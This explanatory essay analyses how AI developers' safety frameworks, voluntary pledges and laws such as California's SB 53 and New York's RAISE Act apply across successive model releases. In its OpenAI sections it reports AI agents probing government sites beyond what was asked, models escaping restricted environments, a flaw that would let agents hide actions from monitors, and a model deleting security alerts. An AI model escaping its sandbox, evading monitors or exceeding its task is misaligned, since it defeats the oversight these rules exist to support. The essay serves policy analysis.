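The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be current. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and markets change, but their download page offered no later version in May 2026. A legal update from Mondaq (2026) dates them July 18, 2026, which is probably a mistake for July 18, 2025.

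### Changes by outsiders

Different rules apply if Corran, an independent company, modifies Finch 2. Corran takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Finch 2 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Corran would have to use more than about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to meet that test.

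Harrow may keep its training compute secret. If Corran cannot reasonably know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For an original model without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²³ FLOP. Corran's documentation then has to cover only its own changes. But because Finch 2 poses systemic risk, Corran must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that Harrow could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

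The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently be this large, and expects the rule to matter more as companies spend more on changing models. The threshold looks high for safety commitments, since Corran could remove Finch 2's refusals with far less training. The guidelines leave some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying question is how much the model changed. But the Commission's *General FAQ* assures companies that they become responsible only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies by the one-third figure.

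It also matters who modifies the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and it treats control of the weights as an important factor. If Harrow keeps the weights, a customer's fine-tuned version may count as Harrow's own work, and therefore as the same model.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

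The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice contains something close to a no-worse clause. A developer may skip some checks on a model if it can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might be exempt from some checks on biological weapons risk but not from those on hacking.

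The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the chapter was published, or the developer must have put it through the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the EU's AI Office a report. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

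The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The developer must also leave a margin for uncertainty.

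METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, can exempt a similarly safe or safer model from two requirements. A developer normally gives independent evaluators access to its most capable model versions after release, and repeats the full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk is exempt from the evaluator access for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly reassessment.

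The benchmarks measure dangerous ability, so a more capable model will not become eligible just by refusing better. Wren might qualify, and so might a patch that only fixes errors. Finch 2 Code would probably fail on hacking if the extra training had made it a better hacker, though it might still pass on biological weapons. Finch 3 would probably fail on several risks. If a model is known to have become harder to monitor, as OpenAI's Astra did, that could also disqualify it on the risk of humans losing control of it.

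The exemption is sensibly narrow, but the developer makes the initial judgment about whether its own model qualifies. It is also generous to let a model that predates the chapter serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's own assessment.

### *TiVo v. EchoStar*

Judges face a similar problem when a company redesigns a product that a court has told it to stop selling. The closest precedent is an American patent case that TiVo brought against EchoStar in 2004. TiVo owned a patent on technology for recording a television program while playing it back, and EchoStar's satellite receivers could do the same. A jury found that the receivers infringed the patent and awarded TiVo about $74 million. The trial judge then issued an injunction requiring EchoStar to stop making and selling the infringing receivers and to disable the recording function in existing ones, with some exceptions.

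EchoStar redesigned the software instead, which it said took fifteen engineers a year and 8,000 hours. The original software indexed the video so that viewers could jump to a particular point, while the new version estimated the position from average frame rates. In one series of receivers, the engineers also removed one of eleven memory buffers. Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit alters test for contempt in patent cases* explains that EchoStar downloaded the new software into some of the same receivers that the jury had found to infringe.

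The trial judge held EchoStar in contempt of both parts of the injunction, imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million and required it to get approval for future workarounds. A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, upheld the decision by two to one in *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (2010). The court then set that ruling aside and reheard the case en banc, meaning before its full bench.

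In April 2011 the full court announced a new test for whether a redesigned product breaches an injunction. The patent owner must prove that the new product is "not more than colorably different" from the old one, meaning that the differences are only superficial, and that the new product still infringes the patent, according to IPDuck's *En Banc Federal Circuit Clarifies Law of Contempt* (2011).

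To apply the first part, a judge asks whether the company has changed or removed any of the features that the patent owner relied on to prove infringement at trial. If it has, the judge asks whether the change is significant, which is less likely if it would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. If the change is significant, the contempt case ends, even if the new product also infringes, and the patent owner has to bring a new case. If the change is not significant, the judge checks the redesign against every element of the patent claim, interpreting the claim as the court did at the original trial. The law firm Finnegan notes that judges should also consider the policy of encouraging legitimate "design-arounds", in which a competitor finds another way to do the job.

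The appeals court held that EchoStar's effort and good faith were no defense, but that the trial judge had used the wrong test (Justia, *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corp*, 2011). It canceled the finding of contempt on the first part of the injunction and sent that question back to the trial judge. The companies settled soon after the opinion (WilmerHale, *Federal Circuit Patent Updates*, 2011), so the trial judge never decided whether the new software was different enough.

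The court voted seven to five to uphold the finding that EchoStar was in contempt of the order to disable recording. EchoStar argued that the order was too unclear to forbid new, non-infringing software, but the majority held that EchoStar should have raised this by appealing the injunction, as Mondaq's *Federal Circuit changes law for post injunction contempt proceedings* explains. The five dissenters thought the order was too unclear to enforce through contempt. They would also have found the redesign more than colorably different without sending the case back, according to *Patent Contempt* by WilmerHale, which represented TiVo.

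### When every weight changes and the behavior does not

Suppose a court finds that Harrow's AI model, Finch 2, unlawfully helps hackers. It orders Harrow to stop selling the model and anything not more than colorably different from it. Harrow then trains Finch 3 from scratch, so every weight is new. In a test with 500 hacking requests, Finch 2 helped with 300 and Finch 3 with 290.

Under *TiVo*, the result would depend on how the plaintiff had proved the original case. If the plaintiff relied on the test, the court would compare how readily the two models help hackers, which has barely changed, and the new weights would not matter. A court that asked whether the change was obvious would probably give it little weight, because AI developers retrain models routinely. The judge would then run the same test with the same grading rules, and Finch 3 would fail.

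But suppose the plaintiff had won by showing how Finch 2 became dangerous, for example that Harrow had trained it on a leaked collection of hacking tools and left out a standard filter. Harrow then leaves the collection out of Finch 3's training and adds the filter, but the model learns the same skills from other data and the filter misses most requests. Both features the plaintiff relied on have changed significantly, so Harrow could demand a new trial before the court considered the 290 answers.

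Partial improvement is also a problem. If Finch 3 helps with only 90 requests, it probably differs significantly from Finch 2, which would be enough to defeat a contempt claim even if helping with 90 is still unlawful. A patent owner in this position can at least sue again, but Finch 3 might be off the market before the second trial ends.

*TiVo* is a patent precedent, and a judge enforcing a safety order would have good reason to depart from it. Patent law gives a redesigner some benefit of the doubt because the public gains when a rival finds a new way to record television. That reason does not apply to a developer who redesigns a model that helps hackers so that it still helps them.

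Better wording would avoid most of the problem. An order or promise could say that no model Harrow makes available, under any name or inside any product, will help with more than 2% of the requests in a specified type of test. Nobody would then need to ask how closely Finch 3 resembles Finch 2. The order requiring EchoStar to disable recording had a similar advantage because it named the function and the boxes, and the same boxes still recorded television with new software.

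## Voluntary pledges and safety frameworks that developers can rewrite

Harrow can rewrite its promise about Finch later, however carefully it words it now, if nobody else has to agree to the change. AI developers can do the same with most of their promises to governments, and with the safety frameworks in which they set out how they will test and protect their models.

### Three pledges to governments

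Seven companies accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed it.

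| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models "overall more powerful" than the company's current best (September 2023 wording) | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Frontier models |
| Changes | No procedure | Approaches "may evolve" if the company publishes its reasons | Companies meet regularly to update standards |
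| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date | No end date, but it may later become law |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

The September 2023 version of the White House pledges closed the July version's loophole for developers just behind the leader, because a company now compares each new model with its own "current" best one. But it is unclear what "current" means. Suppose Harrow signed when Finch 2 was its best model, then launched Finch 3, and then a cheaper Finch 3 Lite whose power falls between the two. The pledge covers Lite if "current" refers to the day of signing, because Lite is more powerful than Finch 2, but not if it refers to the day of each launch. Wren, which is weaker than Finch 2, isn't covered either way. This limit applies only to pledges that mention particular models, such as those on red-teaming (testing by simulated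 attack) and public reports. Harrow's promise to research AI's risks to society would continue whatever it released.

The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the three. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below thresholds that the company sets itself, it must not develop or deploy the model. Signatories agreed to three fixed outcomes, such as managing risks effectively, and to eight numbered paragraphs on how to achieve them. The change clause allows only the approaches in the numbered paragraphs to evolve. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is in one of those paragraphs, so a company could arguably drop the promise and still comply, provided that it publicly explained why. California law now also requires large developers to explain significant changes to their frameworks.

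Under the 2026 accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team and an outside auditor to check those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee all this. These duties concern the company's procedures, so they would carry over from one release to the next with little need for a scope clause. They are weak because the accord says only that companies "should" meet them, although the signatories added that each company was "committed to doing this", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises it and that the signatories left open who the auditors would be and what they would test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of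 accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that makes such a promise publicly and then breaks it. That threat would not restrain companies that never promised. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

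Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have joined six governments in the newest pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

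### How well companies kept the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen signatories of the White House pledges. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models and whether it has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, available by December 31, 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the four researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their colleagues.

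OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cutoff, came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its pledges, since most of them did not require it to publish evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual results it describes fit 17%.) Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no audio or image models.

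The study also provides little evidence about successive releases, because the researchers looked at one flagship model per company at one date. If a company had tested its 2024 flagship carefully but skipped the tests on the next one, its score would have been the same. OpenAI's score of 83% covers its record up to the end of 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since.

The signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks included only ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, were missing. METR compared what the frameworks contain and did not check whether companies follow them. The Future of Life Institute's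 finding about weakened pause promises also concerned what developers had promised, which is easier for outsiders to check than what they do.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to GovAI. Version 2.2, in place by May 2025, paired each dangerous capability with the safeguards that Anthropic would need. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless the company could be certain it would be safe. By METR's count, eight of twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for updates.

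Anthropic rewrote its framework two months after METR's count. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, dropped the pledge to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It set out those plans as a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and regular "Risk Reports" on the dangers of Anthropic's models, with provisions for outside review.

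The main reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was competition. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, also thought that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

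In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can also change the new policy whenever it likes, so thezvi treats it as a plan that rests on trust. Thezvi also argues, and this is harder to answer, that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what the industry must do to keep AI safe, then by its own account anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient.

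The new policy is easier to check in some ways. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to match everything that participants in its public bug bounty program could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on October 6 and preserves the goal's original wording. Outsiders can compare a dated goal with the result much more easily than they can judge whether a risk is "acceptable". But Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and it can revise its goals.

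According to Anthropic, version 3.2, of April 29, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, request outside review of a Risk Report and requires the trust to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed ten weeks later. With revisions this frequent, a customer who read the policy in February would have needed to reread it before each new model.

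### Who decides that a threshold has been met

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, and on November 10, 2026 it amended the prospectus to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, the company had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

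Declaring a threshold met based on a forecast is useful for covering later models, because precautions can begin before the next model exists. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic wrote the threshold, gathered the evidence and made the decision. Anthropic has a reason to disclose such a decision, because companies risk legal trouble if they mislead investors in a prospectus, but the decision is still Anthropic's alone.

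The Trust could in principle act as a check. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the prospectus, reports that the founders largely control the company through a special class of shares and can overrule the Trust together with the employees. It also reports that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic is therefore trying to achieve the speed-up that its own policy treats as a danger. Its managers may still judge the evidence honestly, and in this case they declared the threshold met before observing a model that met it.

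Under a policy with a binary trigger, such a declaration could have stopped training, but the current policy gives Anthropic much more freedom to choose its response. Twenty days after the amended prospectus, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research. It also wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, that this framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, that is a serious gap, because a model can speed up AI research without ever going on sale.

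### Binding oneself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Karnofsky used this image for what people wrongly thought Anthropic had done, and an Anthropic board member used it for what the new policy avoids. Odysseus' plan works because his crew can refuse to release him, as the wife of Parfit's Russian nobleman can refuse to release her husband from his commitment. A company that only publishes a policy gives no one else that power, so it can still rewrite the policy.

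The case for a fixed promise is strongest when a model is about to cross a threshold. By then Harrow has paid for the training, and the dangerous model is probably also its best product. Its managers have a strong incentive to decide that they set the threshold in the wrong place, and they may sincerely believe it. A promise made years earlier, when nobody knew which product it would delay, is less likely to be biased this way. Other people also plan around such promises. An engineer may join Harrow because of its policy, or a legislator may decide that a law isn't needed.

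However, the people who write a promise early know less than those who later have to carry it out. OpenAI's revisions show that flexibility can weaken or strengthen a framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved the risk that models will manipulate people's opinions out of the framework, to handle it through usage rules and other measures. Later models could therefore become much more persuasive without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

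The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, while its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. The changes OpenAI described at that point mostly added protections, although the timing invites suspicion. One change requires monitoring whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Because the rule sets an old release as the minimum, it covers every stronger successor. OpenAI could add it only because the company can amend its framework.

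Some developers say that pausing would only help less careful rivals, and this argument is more difficult to assess. Suppose Harrow's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Harrow holds it back, a rival called Bexley will sell the same customers a model with a 3% chance. If only one of the two models will be released, Harrow's pause raises the risk from 2% to 3%. But if Bexley will release its model anyway, and the risks are independent, Harrow's release raises the total from 3% to about 5%. The developers' argument assumes something like the first case, but the second seems at least as likely in a market where several companies sell leading models. Even in the second case, Harrow might lose money and influence by pausing that it would have used to make the industry safer. That loss would be real, but a company can easily exaggerate it.

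Every developer can also make this argument about its competitors. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. If they are right, a developer that promises to pause unilaterally will probably break that promise, and GovAI's preference for honesty about this makes sense. But such honesty leaves the public with less protection than the old promises seemed to offer.

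### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can try to avoid the dilemma by making its promise conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI's framework has a clause about less protective rivals.

Suppose two companies, Harrow and Bexley, each promise thirty days of outside testing unless a competitor with a comparable model tests for less. Each has some reason to keep its promise, because cutting its own testing would free the other to do the same. Then a third company, which has promised nothing, launches a comparable model after five days of testing. Harrow and Bexley are now released from their promises, and without a minimum, either could cut its testing to zero. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival, which here would mean at least six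 days of testing. The least careful serious competitor would still strongly influence everyone's standards.

Harrow could instead promise to pause if Bexley does. That promise takes almost no effort to make, and if Bexley makes the same one, each can wait forever for the other to pause first. Each would also need to know that the other had stopped, which is difficult when most training happens in private. An outside body could solve part of this problem by inspecting both companies and announcing when the condition is met. If Harrow judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable and has worse safeguards, the condition becomes another part of the promise that Harrow can interpret for itself.

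### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its AI agents did more than anyone had asked while searching federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI later gave a different incident as the reason for the pause, in which a research model had exploited a configuration error that month to get limited access to the internet.

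OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It did not specify the safeguards or name anyone outside the company who had to agree. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, cut its research systems off from the internet and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* implies that the pause would have begun around September 20, but KQED reports that the company decided on it on September 25.

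The public learned on October 23 that training had resumed. The day before, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had published results from a pilot review they did earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. The groups had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

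So a leading developer paused by itself, to its own disadvantage, while its rivals carried on. That counts against the claim that no company can ever pause alone, though eleven days is far shorter than the pauses that solving a hard safety problem might require. The episode is weaker evidence that written promises work, because OpenAI presented the pause as a response to a security failure and might well have paused without any framework.

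OpenAI soon returned to releasing dangerous models under restrictions. On November 5 it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT‑6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws and that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It also held back GPT‑6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

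On September 28, three days after OpenAI announced its pause, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to temporarily stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he argued that AI companies had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their call. OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states, but on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

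## Laws that hold a developer to its published framework

California already had a law covering the industry's largest companies when OpenAI made that argument. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law lets the state enforce a safety framework that the developer writes and could previously ignore without legal penalty. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the arrangement behind the law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

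### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier models", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to large developers, which have trained or started training such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

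A model's computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose Harrow earns enough to count as large. Finch 3 had 10²⁶ FLOP of new training, exactly at the limit, so any further training would bring it under the law. Harrow could not avoid this by splitting the extra training into ten small updates, because each one counts toward the total. Finch 2 and Wren are well below the limit.

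A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards they trigger, outside testing and risks from models used only inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for most of these, so Harrow chooses its own thresholds.

SB 53 requires the framework to address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition covers cyberattacks by the model, but a person who follows Finch's hacking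 instructions is the one committing the attack. Harrow's promise that Finch will not give such instructions may therefore be unenforceable under SB 53, even if Harrow puts it in the framework.

A developer must publish a report before or when it launches each new frontier model or "substantially modified" version. A large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow the framework, so this duty applies to each release. Harrow couldn't avoid it by calling a launch to two million subscribers a preview, because the law covers any release to outsiders unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Harrow has more freedom with updates, because its own framework has to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial.

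Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a banned misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law does not define a single violation, so the attorney general might count a release that breaks several promises as one violation or as several. The law gives the attorney general no express power to block a release. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report violations, which matters because outsiders seldom see a developer's internal tests.

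### Weakening a framework just before a release

Suppose Harrow's framework promises thirty days of outside testing for every frontier model, and Finch 4 is behind schedule.

| Date | What Harrow does | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Starts outside testing of Finch 4 | Comply with the thirty-day promise |
| March 8 | Cuts the promise to ten days | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
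| March 12 | Launches Finch 4 after eleven days of testing | Publish the release report by launch |
| April 7 | Publishes the new framework and its reasons | This is the last day to do so |

On March 12, Harrow's website would still show the thirty-day promise. The attorney general could argue that Harrow must comply with the framework it publishes, so an unpublished revision cannot excuse the launch. Harrow could answer that the law allows 30 days for publication because a change can take effect before it is published. The law's wording supports both arguments. The old text on the website might also be a misleading statement about how Harrow manages its risks.

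Harrow can avoid the argument by publishing the new framework and its reasons on March 8. The launch four days later would then comply with SB 53, even though Harrow had trained Finch 4 and started testing it under the old promise. The law requires a developer to follow its current framework, even for models whose development began under an earlier one. The change needs no outside approval or waiting period. In February 2026, SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

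A developer that wants to weaken a promise has to do so before launching a model that would break it. If Harrow had launched Finch 4 on March 12 and changed the framework on March 13, it would have broken the promise that applied at launch, and nothing in SB 53 excuses a breach because the developer later amended its framework.

The law requires a developer to justify a change but sets no standard for a good reason, so "Our competitors test for ten days" would probably be enough. The reason must still be honest, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Harrow wrote that ten days of testing find as many dangers as thirty, after its own testers had reported the opposite. The attorney general could seek a penalty for that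 statement, and a safety employee who disclosed the testers' report would have legal protection. An honest but weak reason would still give customers and legislators a dated record.

California could close most of this gap by requiring thirty days' notice before a developer changes its framework, or by applying the old framework to any model whose training had already begun. Either rule would also delay improvements unless it covered only changes that weaken protection. Someone would then have to decide which changes weaken protection, and this can be hard. Some people read OpenAI's 2025 revision as a loosening, for example, while others saw mostly a change of format.

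### The dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and announce that it means something narrower than readers thought. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT‑5.3‑Codex on February 5, 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect.

The dispute concerned the safeguards against misalignment (behavior the developer did not intend) that OpenAI's framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The requirement does not mention long-range autonomy, which appears only in the risk description beside it, in a passage about models that could get around the company's own sandboxes and monitoring.

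A separate table defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model with this ability is also rated High or Critical in any category, the table suggests a report on its misalignment safeguards. This helps OpenAI's case a little, because the table would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating already required such safeguards. But the table would still serve a purpose for a model rated High only in biology, so it is also compatible with the stricter reading.

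The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of developers.

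OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the safety report published with the model, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original wording was unambiguous.

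The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. In one, it set off alarms, found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". However, the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure such autonomy.

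OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but on autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The company probably didn't have them. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it checked their activity only after the fact. It conceded in its safety report that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use, so the choice between the two readings mattered.

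If the note changed the framework's meaning, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had until March 7 to publish a modified framework with a justification. If it only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had no further duty. Before SB 53, OpenAI could settle that question itself, but now a court could decide it. OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defense, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. A judge could still treat an honest misreading as less severe. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might apply that rule to frameworks, though SB 53 does not require it.

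The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding for or against OpenAI appears to have followed. California sued the company in November 2026, but over a different incident and under the state's law on unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The legal question is therefore still open, and OpenAI has faced no known penalty for reinterpreting its promise when it released the model.

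The dispute may also encourage developers to make vaguer commitments. It arose because OpenAI's framework required particular safeguards at a particular rating. A breach would be much harder to prove if a company had promised only to "apply appropriate protections."

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

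The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires developers to comply with a framework and report on each release, as California's law does. It also has the same 30-day rule, so Harrow could weaken its framework before launching Finch 4 in New York just as easily as in California.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
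| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years or when its information materially changes |
| Who can sue over a broken framework | The attorney general | The attorney general |

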